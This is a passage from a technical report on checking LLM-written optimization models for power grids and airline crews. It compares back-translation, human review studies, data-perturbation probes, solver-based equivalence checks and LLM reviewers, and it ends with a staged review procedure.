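In the three-plant example, this comparison would flag a reserve of 0.03, because that number isn't in the request. It would not flag a missing reserve constraint. The number 30 appears twice in the request, as the reserve in megawatts and as plant B's price in dollars, and matching by value alone cannot tell them apart. A table that gives every number a unit and a role makes the omission visible. Here are some of its rows for a model without the reserve constraint:

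| Value in the request | Unit | Role | Where the model uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | MW | Demand | Supply equals demand |
| 30 | MW | Minimum reserve | Nowhere |
| 30 | $/MWh | Price of plant B's power | Objective |
| 300 | $ | Charge for switching on plant B | Objective |
| None | | Plants B and C start switched off | Objective |

A user who can't read an equation can still see that "Nowhere" is wrong and that the last row is an assumption. An ordinary program should list the numbers in the request, so that the LLM can't skip one. The LLM can propose the roles for the user to correct.

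A grid model has thousands of numbers, too many to read. Sadeghi and colleagues tried ranking the LLM's guesses by the solver's estimate of how much each one affected the result, but found no clear benefit. A simpler approach is to show the user only the values that the LLM guessed, converted to another unit, or didn't use.

### Translating the model back into prose

Gurobi's guide recommends that the LLM restate the problem as an objective and a list of constraints before it writes any code. The user can then check whether the LLM's assumptions are right and whether any of the user's own are missing. The guide also recommends using mathematical notation, even if the user can't follow it, because this tends to produce better code, so the LLM has to restate the problem in plain words as well.

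*Back-translation* starts from the finished model, so it can reveal coding mistakes that a restatement written before the code can't. In Liu and colleagues' system, an LLM uses the request to list the parts that the model should have, then writes the model. A second prompt has the LLM describe the finished model without seeing the request. A third has it compare this description with the original list, and the LLM revises the model if they differ.

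Removing this check lowered accuracy from 45% to 29% on IndustryOR and from 66.7% to 55.2% on MAMO's complex problems. A similar check, which puts the solver's plan into words and looks for absurdities, added 4 and 13.6 points on the same two benchmarks. These tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak LLM. Stronger LLMs leave out fewer standard constraints, so these checks may help them less.

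Back-translation by the same LLM can repeat a misreading. If the LLM wrongly counts crew rest from landing, its list of expected parts, the model and the description will all contain the same error, and the check will pass. The check can catch errors the LLM makes when it turns its first reading into a model, but not errors in that reading.

The paper's separate test of error detection doesn't measure this problem, because it compared the descriptions with structures that people had labelled. In normal use, the LLM's own reading replaces those labels. Liu and colleagues ran the test on 30 correct models and 270 faulty ones, which they made by randomly deleting or rewriting parts of the correct ones. The reported precision was 83% to 92%, depending on difficulty, but a checker that rejected every model would have scored 90%, because nine out of ten were faulty.

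Starting a new session with the same LLM doesn't solve the problem. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six LLMs check answers to questions about medical images, each time in a new session and without naming the answer's source. For all six, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it was their own, by a factor of 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, an LLM that accepts 20% of another LLM's wrong answers would accept 37% to 68% of its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that LLMs miss errors in their own output that they can catch when the same errors come from outside, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5%. The exact figures may not apply to optimization models, but there is little reason to expect the tendency to disappear.

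A different LLM is a better choice of reviewer than the one that wrote the work, but the two LLMs' errors are not independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of LLM-written work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts). Two reviews by the LLM that wrote the work found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that LLM and one by a different LLM found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the other LLM, so the improvement may have come from the other LLM being a better reviewer. The result is tentative because Song excluded one set of records of uncertain origin and couldn't verify the remaining records from the original LLM. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different LLMs often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate LLMs do so more often.

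The user should therefore make the final comparison, and the description of the model has to be specific enough for the user to spot an error. "Crews get at least ten hours of rest between duties" fits both the correct rule, which counts rest from the end of duty, and a faulty one that counts it from landing. A crew planner would catch the error in "A crew that lands at 22:00 and goes off duty at 22:30 may report again at 08:00", because the earliest legal time is 08:30. Removing comments and variable names from the code before another LLM describes it also helps. If the code calls a quantity "reserve", the description probably will too, even if the formula calculates something else.

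### The capture-the-flag experiment

Even with plain wording and careful readers, errors may still go unnoticed. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 adults to check rules for a game-playing agent. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also recruited experts in *formal methods*, the use of logic to specify and verify systems.

The game was a simple version of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 cases, each with a starting position and a set of rules for blue's movements. For each case, they had to decide whether the rules allowed only winning plans, allowed a losing plan, or allowed no plan at all. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true at which times, and participants saw them as formulas, English text or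 decision trees. Participants had instructions and practice questions beforehand, and earned money for each correct answer.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. But half of all the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved everything without reading would have scored about 50%.

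Participants usually judged valid rules correctly, but when the rules allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A reviewer can make the same mistake by approving an optimization model because the solver's plan looks sensible.

People who knew formal methods tended to score only a little higher. The 13 participants most familiar with the subject were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Participants preferred the English version to the formulas, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. This is a reason for caution about back-translation, although the English here translated the formulas symbol by symbol and didn't spell out their consequences, as "may report again at 08:00" does.

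### Does working through examples help?

Siu also worked on the follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), which tested whether people judge rules better if they have to work out examples. The 55 participants each judged ten rule sets in a similar game. Some had to draw routes before they answered. To approve the rules, they had to draw three winning routes that the rules allowed, and to reject them, one losing route. For one group, a program also refused any route that broke the rules.

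| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with a program checking each route | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, so drawing took up to twice as long for no clear gain. The overall average of 65% isn't necessarily an improvement on the earlier 45%, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People were about as accurate on invalid rules as on valid ones. The evidence that people tend to approve invalid rules therefore comes mainly from the first experiment, though Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of people trained in logic.

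The routes people drew suggest why drawing didn't help more. Without the checking program, 34% of the routes broke the rules, which means many people had misunderstood the rules. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn routes that did follow them. These people had found winning routes, but no number of winning routes can rule out a losing one, and a single losing route would have been enough to show that the rules were invalid.

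### What carries over to optimization models

To find out whether a model lacks a constraint, a reviewer has to consider everything the model allows and look for a plan that nobody should carry out. This is harder than confirming that one plan looks good, and that is true for rules about flight crews as well as rules about flags.

Other features of the experiments make 45% a poor estimate for a grid or an airline. All the participants were new to the game, and 49 of the 62 had little or no familiarity with formal methods. Temporal logic nests conditions about time inside one another, whereas most constraints in a planning model are sums and limits. A solver also picks one plan from those the model allows, so a reviewer can at least inspect that plan before people use it. These differences favour the reviewer of an optimization model.

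Real models, however, are probably harder to check because they are longer. The rule sets in the study were no longer than a paragraph, which Siu told MIT News was "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system." Siu's team doesn't claim that its numbers predict how well people would check a real robot, and they are no better at predicting how well people would check a unit commitment model.

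The researchers' suggestions may be more useful than their percentages. One is to show people several versions of the rules and ask which is valid, so that "yes" is no longer the easy answer. A crew planner could see 08:00 and 08:30 side by side and choose the earliest legal report time. For the reserve constraint, the two versions might be "counts only running plants" and "counts all plants". Siu and colleagues also wonder whether the training of auditors and lawyers, who look for loopholes professionally, would help. This work doesn't yet provide experimental support for either idea, but both are easy to try.

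### Trust in the machine's version

Participants in the game approved bad rules even though no AI had recommended them. An LLM that presents its model with a fluent explanation may add *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny. The explanation can make reviewers more confident without improving their review. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI, in which people performed very poorly even when their trust and sense of understanding had increased.

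People don't always trust AI too much. In *Do AI assistants help students write formal specifications?* (Capozucca, Yampolskyi and colleagues, 2025), 16 computer science students wrote a specification without help and then a similar one with ChatGPT. Their specifications were no more correct with ChatGPT, and most of the students had little trust in it. Those who trusted it least tended to do better work, but this doesn't prove that distrust helps, since stronger students may be better at noticing ChatGPT's mistakes. The study was small, had no separate control group and used 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT.

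Having people think before they see the machine's answer is a promising countermeasure. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which design features that forced people to engage reduced their over-reliance on AI, although participants disliked the features. In a model review, the domain expert could write down the ten most important rules from memory before seeing the LLM's list. The expert would then compare two lists instead of just approving one, and might remember the noise permit.

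### Experts on familiar ground

Grid operators and crew planners may well do better than the people in these experiments, because they know the rules from daily work and may have used a similar model for years. They would immediately notice a strange result, such as a nuclear plant that shuts down for an hour.

There is some evidence that experts find many faults when they have enough time. In *OptiMind* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), operations research faculty and PhD students reviewed three established benchmarks and found that 50% of the problems in IndustryOR, 51% in MAMO's complex set and 41% in OptMATH needed correction or clarification. The faults included missing data, wrong answers and ambiguity about whether a variable had to be a whole number. After the experts fixed them, the same LLM's accuracy rose from 40–60% to 70–90%.

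These reviewers went through the problems four times over a month, which is far more time than anyone has to check a day-ahead schedule. Other researchers had worked with the benchmarks earlier and left many of these faults in place. The study shows that experts catch many faults, but not what share they catch, because nobody knows how many remain after the fourth pass.

The reviewers in *OptiMind* were academics, and the participants in the game experiments were mostly members of the general public. None of these studies measured how often grid or airline staff catch errors when they read a model that an LLM wrote. A company that hasn't measured this for its own staff would be unwise to treat a planner's approval as proof that the model is right.

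### Two reviewers with different information

A second reviewer adds less if both people read the same document and one can see what the other thinks. Li, Huang and colleagues avoided both problems when they checked the 561 tasks in their efficiency benchmark. One expert first saw only the problem statement and the data description, and judged whether the task was clear without its solution. Another saw the models, the code and the solver results. Both submitted their findings before comparing them. If they disagreed on something substantial, a third expert read anonymized copies of the reviews and decided. Any repair led to new checks of the parts it affected.

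The same arrangement could work for a live model. A crew planner, given the request and the list of data fields but not the LLM's model, would write down the rules a legal schedule has to follow and mark anything unclear in the request. A modeller would read the equations and code without the request and describe what they enforce, using concrete cases such as the earliest report time after a 22:00 landing. The modeller would report 08:00, but the planner's rule of ten hours from release, at 22:30, would give 08:30.

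This catches the misreading because the planner's list doesn't come from the LLM. It can also catch an unwritten rule if the planner thinks of it. Afterwards, the modeller should read the request too, since some mistakes are visible only to someone who has read both documents. The user still has to confirm the objective, because the reviewers may not know whether the airline cares more about cost or delays.

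Li, Huang and colleagues don't report how many errors each reviewer found, so the benefit of separating the information is plausible but unmeasured. An airline or grid company could measure it by planting a few known errors, such as rest counted from landing, in some of the models it sends for review. The share of planted errors found would also show whether the reviewers do better than the participants who checked rules for capture the flag.

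## Automatic tests and what they cannot see

A missing rule is hard to notice by reading the model, but it can show up when the data change. In a *probe*, a tester changes a number in the model's data, solves the model again and compares the result with what a faithful model would have to return. The resulting plans are used only for testing.

### A change with a known answer

In the three-plant example, the plants can produce 220 MW together and customers use 90 MW, so the reserve cannot exceed 130 MW. If a tester raises the reserve requirement from 30 to 140 MW, a faithful model has no feasible plan. The model without the reserve constraint still returns plant A at 90 MW for $1,800, which proves it wrong. The tester can predict the correct result before solving, using only the plants' capacities and the demand.

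One probe isn't enough, because different mistakes respond to different changes:

| Probe | Correct model | No reserve rule | Reserve counts idle plants | Reserve rule reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve 5 MW | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 | No plan |
| Reserve 30 MW (the request) | $2,200 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Reserve 100 MW | $2,650 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Reserve 140 MW | No plan | $1,800 | No plan | $1,800 |
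| Reserve 30 MW, plants B and C held off | No plan | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

The model that counts idle plants passes the 140 MW probe because its constraint can't be met above 130 MW either. A test that holds plants B and C off reveals the error. Plant A alone has only 10 MW to spare, so no plan should exist, but all three faulty models return one.

The tester has to change the number where it enters the system, because overwriting the converted figure inside the model would hide any error in the conversion. The size of the new number also matters. Suppose the code wrongly divides the reserve by 1,000. If the tester enters 140, the model requires only 0.14 MW and the plan still costs $1,800, which reveals the error. If the tester enters a million, the model requires 1,000 MW and finds no plan, so the faulty code passes the test.

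Similar probes work for the other examples. In the small grid with a city, if the tester sets the limits of both lines into the city to zero, the city plant should have to produce all 120 MW, at a cost of $7,200. A model that ignores the lines still returns $2,400. For crew rest, the tester can lengthen the post-flight tasks from 30 minutes to 12 hours. No crew that lands at 22:00 could then report the next morning, but a model that counts rest from landing would return the same pairings.

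### ReLoop's threshold test

Working out a prediction for every number takes time. ReLoop, the system by Lian and colleagues, applies one rule to all of them. An LLM lists the constraints and costs that the request mentions, and ReLoop changes the number behind each one by a large factor. It multiplies capacities by 0.001 and demands by 100, for instance. If *z*\* is the original optimal value and *z*′ the new one, the relative change is

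$$r = \frac{|z' - z^*|}{|z^*|}$$

When *r* is below 5%, ReLoop treats the constraint or cost as probably missing and has the LLM repair the code. When *r* is between 5% and 30%, it logs the change but doesn't request a repair. It treats a larger change, or a model that becomes infeasible, as evidence that the constraint or cost is present.

The evidence comes from the solver, so it doesn't depend on the LLM checking its own work. But tightening a limit in a correct model doesn't always change the cost much. In the correct three-plant model, cutting plant C's capacity to almost nothing leaves the cost at $2,200, because the best plan doesn't use plant C. Cutting plant B's capacity raises the cost by 2.3%, to $2,250. Only plant A's capacity has a large effect, changing the cost by 66%. ReLoop's rule would therefore give false warnings for two of the three capacity limits.

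Each false warning leads the LLM to change correct code. ReLoop limits the damage by undoing any repair that moves the optimal value by more than 4%, but good repairs can move it further than that. Adding the missing reserve constraint raises the cost by 22%, from $1,800 to $2,200, so ReLoop would remove the constraint.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31.1% on the retail problems with staged prompting, and adding the probes did not change that. Lian and colleagues report that probing helps more when a problem has one isolated error.

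### Tests that a faithful model always passes

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) replaces the threshold with rules from optimization theory. Each number in the request has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and that role limits how the optimal value can change when the number changes.

The *direction test* uses the fact that a stricter requirement can only remove plans. Let *F*(*R*) be the set of feasible plans when the requirement is *R*, and let *v*(*R*) be the lowest cost among them, or infinity if there are none. Then

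$$R' > R \;\Rightarrow\; F(R') \subseteq F(R) \;\Rightarrow\; v(R') \ge v(R)$$

A model with the reserve rule reversed fails the test, because tightening the requirement makes an impossible problem possible. The model has no plan at a requirement of 5 MW but has a $1,800 plan at 30 MW. A model with no reserve rule passes, because its cost never changes and the test only checks that the cost doesn't fall as the requirement gets stricter.

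An *extreme-value test*, such as the 140 MW probe, can detect missing rules. Li and Hai set a capacity to zero or a requirement very high, then solve a trusted version of the rules with that value. They run the test only if the trusted version has no possible plan. With plant C's capacity set to zero, the trusted version still has a $2,200 plan, so they skip the test and avoid a false warning.

Another test makes an option prohibitively expensive and checks that the model behaves as if the option didn't exist. If plant C's switching charge rises to a billion dollars, the lowest cost should be $2,200, the same as when plant C is kept off. A model that leaves out the charge still runs plant C and returns $2,050.

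The *exchange test* swaps all the data of two interchangeable items. Plants B and C have the same output limits and the same kinds of cost, so swapping their prices and switching charges should only swap their names in the plan. The correct model's plan costs $2,200 before and after the swap. In the model that omits plant C's switching charge, the swap lowers the plan's cost from $2,050 to $1,900, because the omitted charge is then larger.

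### What the tests caught

Li and Hai first ran the tests on 326 correct models and got no false alarms. Their version of ReLoop's threshold test flagged 54.9% of the same models. They then planted single errors in those models, up to three of each type per model. The table shows the share of planted errors that the tests found.

| Planted error | With trusted rules | Without trusted rules |
|---|---|---|
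| Minimizing and maximizing swapped | 100% | 100% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Objective term left out | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| Limits of two constraints swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number multiplied by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Whole objective doubled | 0% | 0% |
| Extra constraint that never affects the plan | 0% | 0% |

With the trusted rules, the tests found 56.1% of the errors in the first five rows. They also flagged 40.4% of the 1,321 faulty models that happened to return the right value.

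The 0% detection rate for missing constraints, measured without trusted rules, is the most important figure for live use. The trusted rules in this experiment were complete benchmark formulations, and anyone who has one has little need for the LLM's model. Without trusted rules, the tests have to take the rules from the model under test, which contains no trace of a deleted constraint. With trusted rules, the tests found all 270 omissions for which those rules confirmed that no plan should exist.

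The zero false-alarm rate also depends on correct roles. When the small LLM Qwen2.5-7B read the roles from the text and wrote the models, the tests flagged 155 models that had the right value. Li and Hai had an LLM examine every case and people check the doubtful ones. They found structural defects in 36 of the models (23.2%), and the flag pointed to the actual defect in only five of those. The other 119 models were right, but Qwen had given a number the wrong role, for example by calling the hours needed per unit a requirement.

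Skipping a test when the label conflicts with how the model uses the number reduced the 155 flags to 13, but it also lowered the share of wrong models that the tests caught from 27.6% to 15.9%. A stronger LLM makes fewer labelling mistakes. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the tests flagged 17 models on MAMO's complex problems, and all 17 had the wrong value.

### Proved blind spots

Li and Hai prove that some errors pass every test of this kind. One such error is doubling the whole objective. It doesn't harm the plan, because the ranking of plans stays the same, but it makes the reported cost wrong, which matters if someone uses that cost in a budget.

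The tests also miss constraints that never bind during the probes, which is a more serious problem. Suppose the LLM invents a limit of 95 MW on plant A's output. When demand is 90 MW, plant A never reaches that limit, so changing the reserve or the prices doesn't expose it. When demand is 110 MW, the invented limit raises the cost from $2,600 to $2,650. Even a probe at that demand wouldn't expose the error, because the model still responds to every change in the right direction. To catch it, the tester would have to know that the right cost was $2,600.

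Tests can miss unit errors in a similar way. If the code multiplies plant B's price by 10, raising the price from $30 to $40 raises the price the model uses from $300 to $400. The cost still moves in the right direction or stays the same, and a prohibitive price still excludes the plant. A probe that changes only this price therefore can't expose the mistake unless the tester has a trusted version to compare with.

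The exchange test can detect this fault. The faulty model uses plant C instead of plant B, at a total cost of $2,250. After the swap, plant C has the cheaper set of costs and the total falls to $2,200, which reveals the fault. But the test needs two comparable items to swap, so it can't check the grid's single reserve figure. It also misses a mistake that the code makes for every plant, because the swap then changes nothing.

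Rules without a number of their own are also difficult to test. Li and Hai audited a model for a bakery chain that has to decide which depots to open. When they deleted the constraint that the Brook depot can ship only if it is open, the weekly cost fell by the $610 opening charge, from $2,760 to $2,150. The tests, which used roles that an LLM had extracted, did not flag the model, though they did catch a swap of the depot's capacity with a store's demand. This gap is a concern for grid models because unit commitment needs a similar link between output and the on-off switch for every plant in every hour.

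### Comparing the mathematics with the code

Probes cover a limited number of changes. When a system produces both written mathematics and code, a program can instead compare the two for every possible plan. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions.

Let *F*_M be the set of plans that the mathematics allows and *F*_C the set that the code allows. ORSMT searches for a plan in each of these differences:

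$$F_M \setminus F_C \qquad \text{and} \qquad F_C \setminus F_M$$

Any plan it finds is a *counterexample*. In the three-plant model whose code omits the minimum outputs, one counterexample has plant A at 90 MW and plant C switched on at 0 MW, which the code allows but the mathematics forbids. If both differences are empty, the mathematics and the code allow the same plans, and a further search looks for two plans that they rank differently. If that search also finds none, the mathematics and the code describe the same problem for the data used.

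ORSMT can catch errors that other checks miss, as it did in an IndustryOR problem about making toys from wood and steel. The written mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code required at least as many boats as planes. The best plan makes 89 trains and nothing else, which satisfies both rules, so the value of 623 matched the reference and ReLoop passed the code. ORSMT exposed the error by finding that making a single plane satisfies the mathematics but breaks the code's rule. With different prices or supplies, the error could have changed the plan.

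ORSMT proved that the code did not match the mathematical model in 1,897 outputs. ReLoop's check of whether the code runs and solves flagged 9.5% of them. The check was not designed to compare code with mathematics, so the low figure mainly confirms that code can run and solve without matching the equations a modeller approved.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Zhang and colleagues tested ORSMT on 3,034 problems, using six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of LLMs from 2024. The mathematics and the code matched in 43.2% of the 18,204 outputs before repair and in 88.2% after. The share that both matched and had the right answer rose much less, from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the matching pairs were still wrong after repair.

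Most of the new matches came from an ordinary program that took whichever version was usable, normally the mathematics, and generated the other from it. This is a good way to prevent coding errors, and it often helped because a third of the original outputs had no usable code. But it copies any mistake in the version it starts from. Of the 7,857 pairs it completed or repaired, 1,717 allowed no plan.

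The goal of one problem was to find the cheapest mix of four tour packages, subject to two capacity limits and two quality minimums. The smallest LLM left both quality minimums out of the mathematics and the code, and left one capacity limit out of the mathematics. Restoring that limit made the mathematics match the code, but the best plan was still to offer no tours, at a cost of zero. With the quality minimums restored, the best plan was 34 packages of one kind and 43 of another, at a cost of 16,300.

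The same search for counterexamples can check a model against the request's rules, if someone writes those rules in a form the program can use. For crew rest, the search would look for a pairing that the model allows but that has less than ten hours between release and report. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 654 outputs. Their check proved that 293 satisfied every requirement it could translate and that 54 broke at least one stated requirement. Another 75 broke only a modelling convention, and the check could not decide the remaining 232. An LLM that misread the request shouldn't write the rules, because they could contain the same mistake and the check would then miss it.

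### Comparison with a trusted model

A company that already has a reliable model can use it as a reference. But two correct models may use different variables. One might have a single variable for a plant's output, while the other splits the output into price bands.

*EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to work out how the new model's variables correspond to the reference model's. A solver finds the new model's best plan, and a program converts that plan into the reference model's variables. EquivaMap then checks, without relying on the LLM's judgment, whether the converted plan is feasible in the reference model and has its optimal value. If so, it treats the models as equivalent.

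With GPT-4, EquivaMap correctly classified all 1,842 pairs of models in its test as equivalent or not. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether two models were equivalent, it recognized the equivalence in only 3.3% of the pairs that differed by a harmless extra constraint.

The perfect score is partly due to wrong models that were easy to detect. Some came from unrelated problems, and others lacked a constraint that was tight at the best plan, so deleting it was likely to change the plan. EquivaMap would miss the earlier error, where the LLM copied the 30 MW reserve as 15, because that model's best plan is also best in the correct model.

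Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method on 562 altered models that they had proved different from the originals. Matching the variables and then comparing the best plans detected 63.7% of the altered models, while comparing only the optimal values detected 55.7%. Running the comparison on many days of past data, including days with high and low demand, should find more of the remaining errors.

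A reference is most useful when the LLM adds a rule to an existing model. The modified model should give the same costs as the original when the rule is disabled, and any difference when it is enabled should come from that rule. A completely new problem usually has no reference.

### LLMs as reviewers

An LLM can read both the request and the optimization model, so it can notice a missing rule that a probe would catch only if someone had listed it. It can also flag a correct rule as wrong.

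OptArgus, by Li, Guo and colleagues, divides the review among four specialist LLM prompts, one each for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code. Another prompt selects which specialists to use, and a program merges their findings. OptArgus raised false alarms on 14.7% of 484 correct models, compared with 51.7% for a single prompt that did the whole review. On 1,266 models with one planted error each, its first finding matched the error's family 76.7% of the time and its exact type 40.3% of the time.

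The results were weaker on the 6,292 real LLM outputs. OptArgus had an F1 score of 0.617, and the single prompt had 0.521. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, and its maximum is 1. Since 33% of these outputs had errors, flagging every output would have scored about 0.50. OptArgus did clearly better than that, but the single prompt did only slightly better.

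The choice of LLM greatly affects how well errors are caught. Li and Hai had several LLMs judge 132 optimization models with planted errors and 60 correct ones, and compared the LLMs' judgments with the automatic tests.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Correct models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai's tests | 47.7% | 0% |
| ReLoop's threshold test | 78.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 53.3% |
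| DeepSeek V4 Flash, one answer | 91.7% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, majority of five answers | 93.2% | 11.7% |

Most of DeepSeek V4 Flash's false alarms called for whole-number variables where the reference models allowed fractions, and an engineer might agree with some of them. The tests provably cannot detect 24 of the alterations. Of the other 108 errors, the LLM found 105 and the tests found one more that it had missed. The tests therefore catch few errors that a good LLM reviewer misses, but if the roles are right, a failed test proves that there is an error and identifies the number involved.

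When Zhang and colleagues ran Liu and colleagues' system, Opt-Verifier, its back-translation check flagged 86.9% of the pairs with a proven mismatch between mathematics and code. It also flagged 58.2% of the matching pairs, or 4,576 of them. Some of those 4,576 flags were probably justified, since many matching pairs had the wrong answer. But even if the check flagged every matching pair with a wrong answer, at least 1,297 of the flags were on pairs with the right answer.

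Opt-Verifier's second check has an LLM judge the plan. For a problem that assigns builders to five stores, the best plan costs 34. The LLM rejected it and proposed an alternative with a stated total of 34, but the listed costs add up to 37. A program should do any arithmetic that a review relies on.

The wording of a review prompt can matter as much as the system around it. Zhang and colleagues had an LLM review 1,452 plans with two prompts. When asked for an overall judgment, the LLM flagged 2% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. When asked to quote the sentence behind each constraint and look for requirements that had no constraint, it flagged 71% of the wrong answers, but also 43% of the right ones. The second prompt is much more useful if a person has time to check the flags.

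### Small questions with definite answers

*VeriSimpl* makes the LLM's task easier by asking about specific plans. A solver uses the model to generate a plan, and the LLM then judges from the request alone whether that plan is allowed. The LLM's judgment should agree with the model.

For each constraint, the solver looks for three plans: one well within the limit, one exactly at the limit and one that breaks it. In a timber storage problem, the capacity was 200,000 units, but the code divided it by 10,000. The resulting limit of 20 allowed a stock of 19 or 20 but not 21. An LLM that reads the request can easily judge that 21 units fit in a warehouse for 200,000, so its disagreement with the solver exposes the error.

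This can also reveal a missing constraint. Without the reserve rule, the solver would return a plan with plant A at 90 MW and the other plants off. An LLM asked whether that plan is allowed only has to notice that 10 MW of spare capacity is less than the required 30 MW.

In a second kind of question, the LLM gets the best plan with one value hidden and has to work it out from the others. If the hidden value is the total profit, the LLM only has to add up revenues and costs. In the timber problem, the faulty code counted the storage cost of the same stock several times, so its total profit differed from the LLM's.

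VeriSimpl has the LLM write up to ten versions of a model and chooses the one with the highest agreement score. A high score also serves as a confidence signal, which a planner could use to decide which models need the closest reading. Agreement is strongest when the LLM works out the whole best plan from the request and reaches the same result as the solver. *VeriSimpl* describes this as precise but rarely available, which makes sense because the solver would be unnecessary if an LLM could do this reliably.

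Low agreement is harder to interpret, since the LLM may have answered the question wrongly. High agreement has the same weakness as back-translation, since an LLM that misreads a rule will probably misread it again when it answers the questions. A crew planner could answer them instead, and could quickly judge a handful of plans just on either side of a limit.

### From textbook problems to a grid

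The typical model in Zhang and colleagues' tests had two to four variables and no more than four constraints. Li and Hai's main tests also used short word problems, and their controlled examples had up to 40 variables. None of these studies tested a full unit commitment model.

Tightening a reserve requirement never adds a feasible plan, however many plants the grid has. Raising demand can, because supply has to equal demand exactly. Suppose a cheap plant can't run below 100 MW and charges $20 per MWh, while a small plant charges $60. Serving 90 MW for an hour costs $5,400 with the small plant, but serving 100 MW costs $2,000 with the cheap one. A direction test that requires costs to rise with demand would flag this model even though it is correct.

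Large models also take longer to solve. Li and Hai's complete set of tests averaged 25 solves per small model and took 0.014 seconds. The direction test alone needs two extra solves per limit, so testing 24 hourly reserve requirements takes 48 solves, or eight hours on one computer if each solve takes ten minutes. For a day-ahead schedule, the tester would have to run the solves in parallel or test only a few of the 24 hours.

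Solvers often stop before proving the exact optimum of a large model, which can produce false alarms. If the cost is known only to within 0.1%, a stricter requirement can appear to lower it by chance. The test proves an error only if the plan found after the change costs less than the lower bound the solver proved before the change.

Exact comparison runs into limits sooner. Within ten seconds, ORSMT decided 94.6% of the 3,034 problems, but only four of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. A hundred plants over 24 hours would have 16,800 constraints if each plant needed seven per hour, before counting any transmission lines. In separate tests on large models, Zhang and colleagues checked individual rules with more time:

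| Constraints in the model | Rule checks decided |
|---|---|
| 20,000 to 50,000 | 52.0% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 82.4% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 13.1% |
| More than 1 million | 0% |

Checking a rule against only the relevant part of a model can be much faster than checking it against the whole model. One check took 2.6 seconds instead of 5,656. However, ORSMT handles only linear models, so it can compare two DC network models but not two AC ones.

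Testing a small copy of the large model is probably the most practical response. Code for a grid normally uses the same loop for every plant and hour, so if it omits the ramp rule for a hundred plants, it will also omit it for three plants over six hours. The tester can solve the small copy in seconds and work out the right answer by hand. This test won't reveal a wrong rating for one line or an error in a rule that applies to only one plant, so those need checks on the full data.

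### Which test finds which error

No single method covers all the errors, and the last one in the table is beyond any test based on the request.

| Error | Test most likely to find it | When the test misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | Extreme-value test, or a search for a plan that breaks the rule | Nobody has listed the rule separately from the model |
| Constraint present but too weak | Probe that holds plants off, or a search for a plan that breaks the rule | The tester tries only values at which both versions agree |
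| Reversed constraint | Direction test | The limit doesn't affect the cost at the values tested |
| Missing cost | Prohibitive price, or exchange test | The best plans never use that option |
| Wrong unit in one number | Exchange test | There is no comparable item, or all of them have the same error |
| Fractions allowed for whole units | Program that looks for fractional switches in the plan | The best plan happens to use whole numbers |
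| Code differs from the mathematics | ORSMT's exact comparison | The model is too large, or both versions have the same mistake |
| Invented limit that rarely matters | Comparison with a trusted model on many days of data | There is no trusted model, or none of the days reaches the limit |
| Rule misread by the LLM | Domain expert's answers about plans near the limit | The same LLM answers the questions |
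| Rule missing from the request | None | A domain expert has to supply it |

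## A review procedure from request to release

A trial solve can reveal that a reserve rule is missing, but a rule based on plant B's noise permit has to come from someone who knows about the permit. A company therefore needs several checks before it acts on an LLM-written model, and it has to decide who does them and in what order.

No grid operator or airline seems to have published a procedure for reviewing LLM-written models. But grid operators document how they change the models and data they already use, and operations researchers have long tested models before relying on them. The procedure below combines these practices with the evidence on LLM errors. Most of the documented practice comes from PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States and publishes its manuals. In the last column, "practice" means companies or researchers already do something similar with human-written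 models, and "proposal" means the step is a suggestion based on the evidence.

| Step | Who acts, and what they see | What they record | What stops the process | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the request | User and domain expert: the request, its numbers and the LLM's questions | Agreed values, units, hours and assumptions | An open question about a rule or number | Proposal |
| 2. Choose an edit or a new model | Modeller: the confirmed request and the approved models | The starting version and what the LLM may change | No approved model fits, and there is no time to review a new one | Practice for data changes, otherwise proposal |
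| 3. Run automatic tests | Modeller: the model, and the rules people confirmed in step 1 | Each prediction and result | A failed test that nobody can explain | Practice, adapted to LLMs |
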